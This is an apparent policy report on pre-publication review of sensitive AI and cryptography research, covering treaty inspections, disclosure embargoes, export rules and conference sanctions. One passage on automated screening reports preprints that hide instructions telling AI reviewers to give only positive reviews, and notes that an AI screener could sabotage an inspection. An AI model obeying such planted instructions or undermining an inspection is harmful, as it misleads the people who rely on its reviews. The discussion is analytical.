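Safety research would also be subject to review. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began largely as a way to make AI do what people want, and researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work. It also made language models far more useful, and companies built their chatbots on it. Article VIII of the treaty, which defines restricted research, explicitly exempts specific applications but not safety work. A safety researcher would have to persuade the division that her method didn't make models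 much more capable, and for some of the best methods that wouldn't be true.

### Methods that would hide AI development from inspectors

Two of the four kinds of research the treaty restricts, distributed training and better chips, matter partly because they would make cheating easier to hide. The treaty would require monitoring of any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen such chips could reach 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the forbidden level of 10^24. That calculation would no longer hold if developers could train one model across many small, distant sites. More efficient chips would also help cheaters, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to conceal.

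The case for reviewing papers on distributed training is quite weak at present, because no treaty exists and there are no inspectors to evade. Distributed training also has ordinary uses, such as letting universities pool machines that none of them could afford alone. The argument for starting review early is that a method published now would still be available after governments signed a treaty.

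Any rule against helping people evade inspection would have to exempt the people who design the inspections. Scher's own remark that small groups of chips are hard to find is useful both to governments and to anyone planning to break the rules. Barnett calls for more research on the cost of developing distributed training, because such training could weaken controls on computing power. Governments would have little reason to trust an inspection system that nobody had been allowed to attack in public, as is true of ciphers.

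### How many papers would a screen flag?

Even a good definition produces many false alarms when sensitive papers are rare. Suppose a conference receives 25,000 submissions, of which 0.5%, or 125, are sensitive. A screen that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag about 110 sensitive papers and 1,240 others. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

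The screen would flag about 1,356 papers, of which about 112, or 8%, would be sensitive. The other 1,244 would be false alarms, and the screen would miss about a dozen sensitive papers. If two specialists each spent half a day on every flagged paper, their combined work would equal about six years of one person's time.

A more accurate screen would help, but its false-alarm rate would have to be very low. If the rate fell from 5% to 1%, the screen would flag about 361 papers, and 31% of them would be sensitive. For half of the flagged papers to be sensitive, the rate would have to fall below 0.5%. Even people who agree on the definition of a sensitive paper may disagree about more than 0.5% of manuscripts.

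Narrowing the pool helps more than improving the screen does. Suppose the review covered only 200 papers on code-breaking, 20 of them sensitive. The original screen, with its 5% rate of false alarms, would flag 27 papers, 18 of them sensitive. It would still miss two sensitive papers, along with any dangerous paper that its authors had described as something other than code-breaking.

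## When should review happen, and how long may it delay a result?

Officials could review research when it is planned, when it produces a result, when the researchers submit a paper, or just before they first present the work in public. An early review can still change how the researchers do the work, but officials have to guess what the results will be. If officials wait until there is a result, they can judge it directly, but careful checking then delays the researchers.

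For code-breaking and software flaws, the best time for review is probably soon after researchers have confirmed a result, while few people know it. How long publication should then wait depends on how quickly defenders can make repairs and how soon someone else is likely to find the same thing.

### Registering research plans

Scher's list of ways to police a halt in AI development includes both an early and a late review. In the early review, called pre-registration, organisations and researchers whose lawful work is close to the forbidden kind would submit their plans to inspectors before starting. Scher thinks software could do much of the checking, making it far faster than review by the ethics boards and drug regulators that already approve studies on people.

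He expects pre-registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. If a forbidden project went ahead, either the inspectors had misjudged the plan or the researchers had avoided registering it.

He points out that it is hard to predict what a piece of research will lead to, as the history of the transformer shows. AI researchers also change direction quickly, because a small experiment may take only an afternoon. They would have to register again after every surprise, or carry on with work that no longer matched the plan they had registered.

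### Screening the results

In Scher's version of pre-publication review, the same organisations would send their results to the inspectors, who would check that the work wasn't banned. Automated classifiers might speed this up. Scher points out that computer scientists sometimes post code as they write it, and that people in high-risk fields would have to stop doing this. Otherwise inspectors might receive a paper whose method had been online for weeks.

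Automated screening has its own problems, which Scher discusses in connection with reviewing code. Outside inspectors would need to verify that the screening happened every time it should. The AI would have to be good at screening, not try to sabotage the inspection, and resist attempts to trick it. Some authors already try to trick AI reviewers. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints containing hidden instructions to them, such as to give only positive reviews. However, a program could alert inspectors that some code contained a new training method without showing them the rest of a company's secrets.

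Scher informally ranks his 12 ideas for monitoring declared organisations by cost and benefit, putting AI review of code first, pre-registration seventh and pre-publication review eighth. The low rank makes sense for a treaty, because people doing forbidden work in secret are unlikely to submit a paper about it. The rank matters less to a government that only wants to keep one finding private for a few weeks.

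### Reviewing a finding before its first disclosure

A review could also begin as soon as researchers have confirmed a result, before they write the paper. Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly reported the cryptographic weaknesses they found. Researchers can write the paper while officials study the finding, so a 30-day review may not delay publication. But this works only if researchers recognise that the result is important. A legal duty to report would also need to define when a result exists, since many apparent discoveries soon turn out to be bugs.

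Review at submission is easier to run because there is a finished text and a clear date. It can take place alongside peer review, as the NSA's did in the early 1980s, though the journal's reviewers then have copies too. But review at submission comes too late for findings already presented in talks. Fouchier described his bird flu method at a conference before the American advisory board had seen his paper, and students routinely present unfinished work in job interviews and thesis defences. A review can keep a finding private only if it happens before the researchers first share the finding with outsiders in any form.

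Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) voluntarily arranged something like this for *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, their preprint on AI-driven malware. Before posting it, they consulted several offices at their university and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. Those conversations influenced what they published and how they planned to control access to the rest. They removed some details from the public version and are working with the university on a process through which vetted researchers could request the code. They posted the preprint while the paper was still in peer review, and they mention no fixed waiting period or official power to stop them.

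### What starts and stops the clock

The table compares delays that authors, companies and governments already use. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University passes reports of software flaws to the companies that can fix them. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for such flaws.

| Practice | Usual length | What starts the clock | If the reviewer does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
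| Company sponsor's patent review | 30 to 60 days, often extendable | Sponsor receives the manuscript | Authors can usually publish |
| US defence contract | At least 10 business days | Contractor asks for approval | Contractor may not publish |
| Possible classification of a grant result | 30 days | Agency receives the result | No stated default |
| US patent secrecy order | One year, renewable | Patent office issues the order | Order lapses unless renewed |
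| US voluntary review of AI models | Up to 30 days | Developer gives officials access | Developer can proceed |
| CERT Coordination Center | 45 days | Center receives the report | Center publishes |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days, or up to 120 after a timely repair | Maker receives the report | Google publishes |

What happens when no one responds, shown in the last column, matters more than the length of the review period. A defence contractor who asks for approval ten days ahead may wait for months, because no reply counts as a refusal. Project Zero publishes a software flaw after 90 days even if the company ignores its report, so the company has a strong reason to start work on a fix.

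Officials reviewing papers have an incentive to delay, because they may get the blame if a paper they cleared helps an attacker, but probably not if a harmless one comes out late. Letting authors publish at the deadline unless officials have objected in writing would partly offset this incentive. In the United States, a compulsory scheme would probably also have to make officials take their objection to a judge.

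Officials can also extend a fixed review period by stopping the clock. US export rules, for example, don't count the days spent on certain checks of a foreign recipient. A good rule would specify which questions stop the clock and for how long. It would also start the clock when officials receive the manuscript, not when they decide the application is complete.

Some delays end when the flaw is repaired rather than on a fixed date, as is normally the case for independent researchers under China's 48-hour rule on software flaws. This is sensible when the maker works quickly, but it gives the researcher no way to hurry a slow one. Project Zero combines a deadline with an allowance for repair. A maker that repairs the flaw within 90 days usually gets another 30 for customers to install the update, while one that misses the deadline gets no extension. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of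 quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a blog post by the security company Trail of Bits, likewise describes a 30-day gap between the repair and the full technical details as current best practice.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) says that embargoes on disclosing a flaw usually last only a few months, but that researchers often wait longer when the flaw is in hardware or an operating system, or when the repair requires a new technical standard. A weakness in widely used cryptography belongs with these harder cases rather than with ordinary software flaws. VandeHei gives no end date for the pause in code-breaking research that the NSA reportedly requested.

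### GPT-2 and release in stages

A delay can also end gradually. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The company feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so it published a paper but released only a small version of the model. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

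In August, two master's students at Brown University had already released a model of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Because OpenAI had described the method in February, its delay could keep such a model from the public only until someone was willing to pay to train a copy. The staged release still gave researchers time to study the smaller versions and work on ways to detect machine-written text. OpenAI set the nine-month schedule itself, without a government review.

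### How long would a result stay unknown?

If rivals find a withheld result at a constant rate, after 90 days on average, the chance that they still don't know it after *t* days is e^(−t/90). The 90-day average is an assumption, though it happens to match one estimate of how far Chinese AI models are behind American ones.

| Days withheld | Chance that rivals still do not know | Average delay to rivals |
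|---|---|---|
| 14 | 86% | 13 days |
| 30 | 72% | 26 days |
| 90 | 37% | 57 days |
| 180 | 14% | 78 days |
| Never published | Falls towards zero | 90 days |

The last column shows how much later rivals learn the result, on average, than if the authors had published at once. Rivals learn it either from the paper or from their own work, whichever comes first, so the average delay is 90 × (1 − e^(−t/90)) days. Waiting 180 days instead of 90 delays them by only 21 more days on average, and never publishing adds another 12. The authors and everyone else who could use the result wait the full extra time.

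Whether this is enough depends on how long the repair takes. If a company can fix its software in 30 days, it has a 72% chance of finishing before a rival finds the flaw. Replacing cryptography takes much longer. Many organisations will need years, though Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to new standards by the end of June 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. That deadline is 207 days after Anthropic published their joint statement, and in this model the weaknesses have about a 10% chance of staying unknown for that long. The companies found them before the statement, so the true figure would be lower. The chance would reach 50% only if rediscovery took about 300 days on average.

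If 90 days is roughly right, secrecy can't last until a slow upgrade is finished. It can protect people who can act within weeks, if someone tells them to. This is a reason to warn defenders immediately, even while withholding the method.

Among other simplifications, this model assumes a constant rate of rediscovery, which may not hold. If rivals follow the same path exactly 90 days behind, they will not have the result on day 80 but will have it by day 100, so an 80-day delay would end before any of them found it. The rate could also jump when a company releases a stronger AI model, because many people can then put the same question to it. Hall, in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem*, reported that in July 2026 a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in California both used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to prove the same result.

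After Anthropic's Mythos attacked HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, Anthropic told the scheme's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published the attack on 28 July. A separate team also attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route with GPT-5.6, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). Studies differ widely on how often software flaws are rediscovered, and few cover a period when anyone could rent a model this capable.

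The rival's identity also matters. An academic who finds the result may publish it, ending the secrecy for everybody. A spy agency would say nothing, so officials might keep delaying a paper long after the delay had stopped protecting anyone. Some rivals may have known the result all along, or may steal it. The model also treats knowing a method as being able to use it, but an attack that needs a large quantum computer is harmless until somebody builds one.

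### What authors lose by waiting

The most obvious risk of a delay is that authors lose credit for being first. If another group publishes in the meantime, the original discovery may look like a confirmation of that group's work. This risk is greatest when other groups are likely to rediscover the result, which is also when delaying publication is least useful.

A short review can cause a long delay if it makes a paper miss a conference deadline. The three largest machine-learning conferences have deadlines roughly four months apart, so missing one usually delays the paper by about that long. An agreement that lets the conference assess the paper confidentially while officials finish their review would avoid this.

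Delays hurt doctoral students and people on short contracts most. Universities usually require a public copy of a thesis, though many allow an embargo of a year or two. A student may still graduate on schedule if the examiners can read the withheld chapter, but employers can't read it. Many academic jobs are advertised in the autumn, so a 90-day delay around then can set an applicant back a year. The same delay hardly affects a senior professor with many publications. Officials could help by confirming to an employer that a withheld paper exists and by letting a few members of the hiring committee read it.

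### Claiming credit for a secret result

Scientists have long had ways to prove that they knew something before they published it. Wasil and colleagues cite Robert Hooke, who published his law of springs in the seventeenth century as a scrambled string of letters that he could later unscramble to prove he had been first. The French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed packets since the eighteenth century. Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the academy a packet on random processes in February 1940 and died that June. When the academy opened the packet in 2000, its contents showed that he had anticipated results for which others had become famous. He got the credit, but other mathematicians had already built the field without his work.

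Wasil and colleagues propose a modern version for AI companies. Researchers would write up a sensitive finding, date it, and store it in an encrypted private repository with a short explanation of why they withheld it. They would publish it when another team published something sufficiently similar, or could choose to publish it if nobody had done so after a set period. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the two teams would still have to share citations, that someone would have to judge what counts as "sufficiently similar", and that useful safety research might come out more slowly. They suggest letting researchers appeal for an exemption.

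Authors can prove a manuscript's date without trusting a repository by making a cryptographic commitment. They run the manuscript through a public formula that turns any file into a short code, called a hash, and publish the code. Nobody can practically recover a manuscript from its hash or write a different one that produces the same code. When the authors release the paper, anyone can run the formula on it and check that the codes match. This proves they had the text by the time they published the hash, but not that the text is correct. Someone could cheat by publishing hashes of several contradictory guesses and later revealing only the right one.

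A zero-knowledge proof goes further, because it lets readers verify that a claim is true without seeing why. Google's quantum researchers tried this in March 2026, after finding a way for a future quantum computer to break elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer computing resources. This cryptography protects bitcoin and much of the web. Craig Gidney, who made the improvement, recalls in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had meant to publish it as usual, but this time people questioned whether he should. The company talked to the US government, according to Google's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, and then published an estimate of the resources the attack would need while withholding the method. Babbush and colleagues wanted the estimate to be public because people who think the attack needs more resources than it does may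 put off replacing their encryption.

The proof covered the most computationally demanding step in the attack, adding two points on a curve. The team wrote a public program that takes a secret design for this step, tests it on about 9,000 random cases, and counts the operations and memory it needs. The program generated the cases from the design itself, so the team couldn't simply choose easy ones. They then used other software to produce a short proof that their design had passed. Anyone could check this proof without seeing the design. They also published the design's hash.

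The proof had its own weaknesses. In April, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits used errors in Google's program to forge a proof of a nonexistent attack that required even fewer resources. Google corrected the errors, and its own result was unaffected. But for two weeks, the software that readers were asked to trust in place of a published method contained those errors.

Google's secret lasted 63 days, according to Ivezic's *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026). On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published a circuit design with similar resource requirements. He had worked out the main idea from the Google team's earlier papers, one of which explained the key trick for a different algorithm. Gidney says the team knew this could happen. A reviewer who read only the March manuscript could easily have missed that risk.

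Gidney no longer recommends the approach. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and Google's paper directly led to a public competition to improve the same calculation. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. If quantum computers could already carry out such attacks, the proof would show criminals whom to threaten for the method. He concludes, "We should just publish openly." Bischoff also thinks the secrecy backfired, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*.

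The proof was much better at protecting the Google team's credit for the circuits. The March paper had already established that the team had them, so Gidney could congratulate Schrottenloher on being the first to match "our circuits".

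## How does the choice of journal, conference or preprint server matter?

Under US export rules, an author may need a licence to explain a code-breaking method at a private workshop but not at an open conference. The government mostly stops controlling unclassified information once it is available to everyone, so the openness of the venue can matter as much as the content of the paper. Journals and conferences can also refuse a paper, but refusal has much less effect once the authors have posted a preprint.

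### What counts as public

The Commerce Department's exemption for published work, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, covers work released through subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, open conferences and public websites. A preprint therefore counts as published as soon as it appears. The exemption treats a manuscript submitted to the organisers of an open conference like one submitted to a journal. Encryption software has to meet extra conditions, so a group that posts code with a paper should check it separately.

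The Bureau of Export Administration (2001), the Commerce Department office that then ran the controls, gave examples of what makes a conference open. A meeting that admits only leading researchers, chosen from those who apply, is still open as long as the organisers let them take notes. The organisers may charge a fee that is reasonably related to their costs, and the conference can be held in any country. Universities still use much the same test, as in North Dakota State University's guidance, *What do I need to know before presenting research results internationally?*

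The State Department's stricter rules for military technology, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, use the term "public domain" instead. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* sets the definition beside the Commerce rule. The definition includes talks at conferences open to the public "in the United States", but it doesn't mention conferences abroad, websites or manuscripts sent to editors. It separately exempts fundamental research at American universities, so these omissions matter most to companies and government laboratories.

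The table shows how the two sets of rules treat the same talk, assuming that it contains controlled information from a company's own research.

| Where the author releases it | Commerce rules | Arms-traffic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Open conference in the United States | No licence | On the list, but the State Department expects prior approval |
| Open conference abroad | No licence | Not on the list |
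| Workshop that forbids notes | May need a licence if foreigners attend | Not on the list |
| Public preprint server | No licence | Not named, though at least one university includes it |
| Manuscript sent to a foreign journal | No licence if the author means to publish | Not on the list |

The AI conference ICML met in Seoul in 2026. An engineer could have presented a new code-breaking method there without a Commerce licence, but a talk on guiding missiles would have needed the State Department's permission.

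Even the first row of the table is less permissive than it looks. The Department of State's proposed rule *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) says that authors must get approval before they release controlled military data at a conference, in a journal or online, and describes this as an existing requirement. On that reading, presenting the data to a large audience doesn't free it from control. The proposal would also have added public websites to the definition of public domain, but the department didn't adopt it, and the old wording was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*.

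Universities have had to fill the gap with their own guidance. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* lists freely accessible websites in its summary of the rule. Stony Brook University's *Conferences, Meetings, Seminars ("Events")* is stricter and tells staff they can't release controlled data even at an open conference. It adds that if their answers to questions afterwards go beyond what is public, they may be providing a "defense service", which needs its own permission.

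For most AI papers, only the Commerce rules matter. Under those rules, posting the preprint first lets an author discuss its contents privately with anyone who isn't under sanctions, though not any details that remain unpublished.

### The San Diego conference

The Pentagon used these rules against a whole conference in August 1982. Scientists from 30 countries, including four scientists from the Soviet Union, had come to San Diego for the annual symposium of the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers. The night before it opened, the Commerce Department sent the organisers a telegram warning that some talks might break export rules.

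The next morning, Pentagon officials called authors to a hotel room and asked whether the Defense Department had sponsored their work and whether they had clearance to present it. According to AIP's *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*, an engineer told *Physics Today* that nobody had asked for a withdrawal, but that the thought of the penalties was enough to prompt one.

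Newspapers reported at the time that authors had withdrawn about 100 papers. *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (Wallerstein, 1982) gives a higher final count of more than 150 out of 626. None of the papers was classified. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to drop two, although he said that everything in them came from the open literature or his group's own experiments.

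The Pentagon had some right to object, because it had paid for the work. Its spokesman said that most of the papers fell under the arms-traffic rules and needed a licence to be presented to an audience that included Soviets, and that many had reached officials only two or three weeks earlier. *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear* (Ackland and Atlas, 1982) quotes Stephen Bryen, a senior Pentagon official, as saying that "a significant security disaster was averted". That is hard to believe of most of the papers. AIP reported that by the following February many seemed likely to be cleared for the published proceedings, where Soviet scientists could presumably read them.

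Another dispute arose in February 1983, when two societies planned a session in New Orleans on military uses of optical fibres, with three speakers. An Army command called one paper sensitive, its author withdrew, the others followed and the organisers cancelled the session. Yet throughout the meeting, in the exhibition hall nearby, Hughes Aircraft displayed its own fibre-optic system, which could have been used in an anti-tank missile. The Pentagon's list of sensitive technologies, which *Physics Today* printed that year, already included artificial intelligence for "cryptographic analysis".

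### Sessions closed to foreigners

Some organisers kept sensitive papers on the programme by excluding foreigners. The National Academies' *Restricted Classes and Conferences* describes a January 1985 meeting on composite materials in Anaheim, California, where all of the more than 500 attendees had to prove US citizenship. The Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark* reported that the Pentagon restricted about 30 papers at another meeting of the optical engineers that year, blocking some completely and allowing the rest to be presented only without foreigners present.

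Many societies disliked having to check passports. *AAAS Survey Scientific Societies Policy on Foreign Attendance* (1986) reports that 12 of the 45 affiliates that replied to a survey by the American Association for the Advancement of Science said they refused to sponsor closed or restricted meetings. William Carey, who ran the association, complained that the policy made it difficult to schedule advanced but unclassified work, and said he could not think of "a faster route to mediocrity".

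President Reagan's 1985 directive on fundamental research was partly a response to these quarrels, but it left the closed sessions in place for applied work. The Department of Defense's current instruction, *Presentation of DoD-Related Scientific and Technical Papers at Meetings* (2016), replaced one from 1987. Under the department's rules, authors may present a paper that officials have cleared for public release anywhere, to anyone. They may present a paper that contains export-controlled data only to eligible people, such as US and Canadian officials. These rules are clearer than the hotel-room interviews because authors can find out before they travel whether they may present.

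### Journals and conferences as reviewers

Editors can also turn down a dangerous paper without a government telling them to. In February 2003, little more than a year after someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals issued a joint statement on security. They said they would sometimes refuse to publish a paper, or ask its authors to change it, if the likely harm outweighed the benefit.

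Journals have rarely needed to hold back research on security grounds. The American Society for Microbiology received nearly 14,000 manuscripts in 2002. It gave extra scrutiny to 313 on especially dangerous microbes and sent two of those for further review. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let authors describe what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin without giving its genetic sequence, because no antidote was known. Existing antidotes turned out to work, and the sequence was published later. This compromise was possible because the authors wanted it and nobody had already posted the sequence.

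The big AI conferences adopted this kind of review later. NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020, when it received 9,467 submissions. It sent 13 to ethics reviewers and rejected four on ethical grounds. Ordinary reviewers can flag a paper, specialists then advise, and the programme chairs decide. Authors also fill in a checklist, which includes a question about safeguards for releasing models or data sets with a high risk of misuse. Much of the review concerns privacy, consent and bias. The volunteers who do it have no access to government intelligence, and few could judge whether an attack on a power grid would work.

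Journals and conferences see a paper late, when a preprint may already have been online for months. Withdrawing the preprint doesn't help much, since arXiv keeps earlier versions available. If a conference then rejects the paper, the authors lose a publication credit, but anyone who has read the preprint can still use the method. Biology's main preprint server, bioRxiv, checks submissions for biosecurity risks before posting them, which is a better moment to intervene, though an author it turns away can still post the paper on a personal website.

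Conferences probably have more influence through rules that authors know about in advance. USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference, requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work and expects those who find flaws to consider warning the people affected. A doctoral student who needs the publication has a good reason to warn the software's maker months before she submits. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want conferences and repositories to also enforce conditions on how people use research, as they write in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*. A repository could make users accept such terms before downloading a model, but it would have trouble enforcing them afterwards.

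### Sanctions that reach the venue

A government can also restrict whom a journal or conference deals with, which affects papers regardless of their content. In September 2003 the US Treasury told the engineering society IEEE, which publishes many computing journals, that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. Congress had exempted "informational materials" from trade sanctions, but the Treasury held that the exemption covered only finished works and that editing a paper, even to correct its grammar, was a service to Iran.

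The Treasury eased its restrictions in stages in 2004. In April it decided that IEEE's peer review and copy-editing needed no licence. Publishers and writers sued that autumn over the remaining restrictions, and in December the Treasury issued a general licence for most ordinary publishing with people in Iran, Cuba and Sudan, though not with their governments.

IEEE had a similar problem in May 2019, after the Commerce Department put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. IEEE told its editors not to use Huawei employees as reviewers, presumably because an unpublished manuscript might contain controlled technology. Chinese scientists protested, and one well-known professor resigned from two editorial boards. Within about a week, the department clarified the rules and IEEE dropped the restriction.

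The NeurIPS dispute of March 2026 began in much the same way. The conference, whose foundation is based in California, announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. The new wording effectively excluded Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reported that senior researchers resigned from their roles and that the China Computer Federation urged people to disengage from the conference unless it changed the rule. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists, announced a boycott. It accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic life, according to *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*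 (Tang, 2026).

The rule was a mistake. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the organisers had linked to a Treasury page covering more restrictions than they had to follow. Some of the Treasury's lists only limit investment in a company and don't affect reviewing its papers. NeurIPS (2026) apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and replaced the link with one to the narrower list of sanctioned people and companies. It said its policy now matched those of IEEE and other conferences.

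In the 2019 dispute over Huawei reviewers and again at NeurIPS, a volunteer-run organisation or its lawyers read a rule more broadly than the government did. They had little reason to read it narrowly, since breaking sanctions can bring large fines and excluding a few authors does the organisation no harm until people complain. A law on sensitive AI papers would probably make conferences just as cautious unless it clearly defined what they could accept.

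### The EU AI Act and released code

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and models, not papers, and it exempts research. In *Position*, an ICML paper, Wernick and Meding (2026) argue that authors can lose this exemption by following common practices in the field. They first made the argument in 2025.

The exemption covers systems and models developed and put into use solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a product goes on the market. A group may lose the exemption when it uploads its model to a public site such as GitHub or Hugging Face, as the big conferences encourage. The Act counts supplying a model free of charge as making it available on the market if this happens "in the course of a commercial activity". Wernick and Meding think European authorities could read those words broadly enough to include a university. The group would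 then have a company's duties, which for a high-risk system include managing its risks and keeping records for as long as the system exists. Fines reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for releasing a prohibited system. The exception for open-source software doesn't cover either kind of system.

The best objection to Wernick and Meding's argument is that a doctoral student who uploads a model once isn't engaged in commerce. The EU's guide to product law says that occasional supplies by charities and hobbyists usually don't count as commercial activity. Wernick and Meding answer that the AI Act is also meant to protect fundamental rights and applies to public bodies, so reading "commercial activity" narrowly would defeat its purpose. No court has settled this. They concede that regulators are unlikely to pursue universities first, and expect the harm to come from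 cautious legal departments. Their argument is more worrying for company laboratories and joint projects with industry, where commercial activity is much easier to show.

Wernick and Meding overstate the conflict when they conclude that conferences require authors to publish models, since elsewhere they say only that NeurIPS encourages it. But ICML asks authors to comply with the Act, so an author could in principle break the conference's ethics rules by releasing a model with a paper. Wernick and Meding suggest that authors release only a model's weights instead of a working system, state that it is for research, or limit its use through the licence, though none of these is certain to work. They would prefer the EU to amend the Act or issue binding guidance. In late 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that the exemptions needed explaining.

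The Act would be a poor way to screen for dangerous research anyway, because its high-risk list concentrates on uses such as hiring, policing and medical devices. It might burden a group that releases demo software for ranking job applicants, but not one that releases a narrow model for breaking ciphers.

### Could AI have a closed venue?

Closed venues already exist for military research. JANNAF, a joint committee of the US armed services and NASA, runs conferences on rocket propulsion. On the clearance form from JANNAF (2025), authors must state whether a paper contains controlled technical information and choose a statement of who may receive it. The Pentagon's narrowest standard statement limits a paper to the department itself, while others allow contractors or other agencies to receive it. The US government has also published a restricted, peer-reviewed journal on sensitive cyber-security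 research.

A restricted venue for AI research could start with code-breaking, where few people do the work. The first problem would be whom to admit. A citizenship rule is easy to check, but it would exclude many AI researchers at American companies and universities, including some who wrote the papers. Admitting named individuals who promise confidentiality would suit the field better, and would also let in foreign engineers who have to repair the affected systems.

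Export law makes closed venues harder to use. A closed meeting isn't open in the Commerce Department's sense, so an author might need a licence to share controlled information there with even one foreign colleague, although she could have published the same information without one. She also couldn't use the exemption for manuscripts to send the paper to a foreign reviewer, because she wouldn't intend to make it public. For such a venue to work internationally, the government would have to license the whole list of participants in advance.

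Peer review at a closed venue would be possible but weaker. In a small field, the few qualified reviewers are likely to be the authors' competitors or former colleagues, and nobody outside can catch what they miss. A small group of cryptographers checked Anthropic's lattice results in two weeks, which shows that a few reviewers can judge a paper quickly, but hundreds of others could then examine the same work. A closed venue could partly make up for the lack of outside scrutiny by paying reviewers to repeat the experiments on a secure computer, which ordinary AI conferences rarely do.

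Lack of credit is probably the biggest obstacle to attracting good papers to a closed venue. Hiring committees count publications they can read and citations they can look up, and they can do neither with a closed paper. The venue could publish each paper's authors and acceptance date, and perhaps a vague title. That would help a young researcher somewhat, though a rival might learn where to look even from a vague title.

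Setting an end date for the secrecy would help with both credit and errors. Linux distributors have done this on a small scale for years, sharing unrepaired flaws on a private mailing list whose rules require publication within 14 days. Cryptographic repairs take far longer, so a closed AI venue would need a longer limit. But if it accepted papers with a fixed date for open publication, authors would eventually get an ordinary publication, so they would have less reason to post a preprint instead.

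## How does publication review compare with screening at the funding stage?

A funding agency can question researchers about a project before it produces results, and those who want the money have to answer. The agency is on firmer legal ground than an official who tries to stop publication of a finished paper, and it can change an experiment instead of suppressing the results. But it has to guess what the research will find, and it has little influence over companies that pay for their own work.

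Agencies screen proposals for two risks. In misuse screening, they consider whether the results could help someone cause harm. In research-security screening, they consider whether a foreign government could gain access to the work through a partner or team member. Misuse screening is most developed in biology, while the official checks that mention AI mostly concern research security.

### The US rules on dangerous biology

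In March 2012, with the bird flu dispute still unresolved, the US government told its agencies to search the life-science projects they funded for dual-use research of concern. If ordinary precautions weren't enough, an agency could classify the work, withdraw the money or ask the researchers to cut details from their papers voluntarily. A second policy, in 2014, made universities do the first check.

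From 2017, a panel at the Department of Health and Human Services also reviewed the riskiest work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic. It saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged, according to Reason (2025). The experiments may have been well designed, but the agencies that funded the research also chose which experiments the panel reviewed.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules and covered more microbes. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave officials 120 days to replace it. According to Reason, the administration had already suspended the policy in January. The order also told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a microbe new and more harmful properties.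 A researcher who breaks the new grant terms could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the order.

The NIH carried out the order at once, ending support for such research in countries of concern and suspending the rest, according to the University of Maine. Forty projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to a feature that the Chinese news site Huxiu republished in September 2026. Critics thought tuberculosis was an odd target because it spreads slowly and is treatable.

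The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for research that is likely enough to produce any of seven outcomes, if the research could also seriously damage society. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct microbe. The policy drops the old list of agents. The government would probably refuse to fund the 2011 bird flu experiments today. The ban would probably also apply to the rebuilding of horsepox, which the old list did not cover.

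Researchers lost some certainty in exchange. Under the 2012 policy, a biologist could check two short lists in a few minutes, but now she has to judge whether her experiment could have "significant negative societal consequences". SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some scientists who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will make things less clear. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could be either too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu.

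Much of the system doesn't exist yet. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on 28 July, kept the flagged projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance to universities, but none seems to have appeared by early December.

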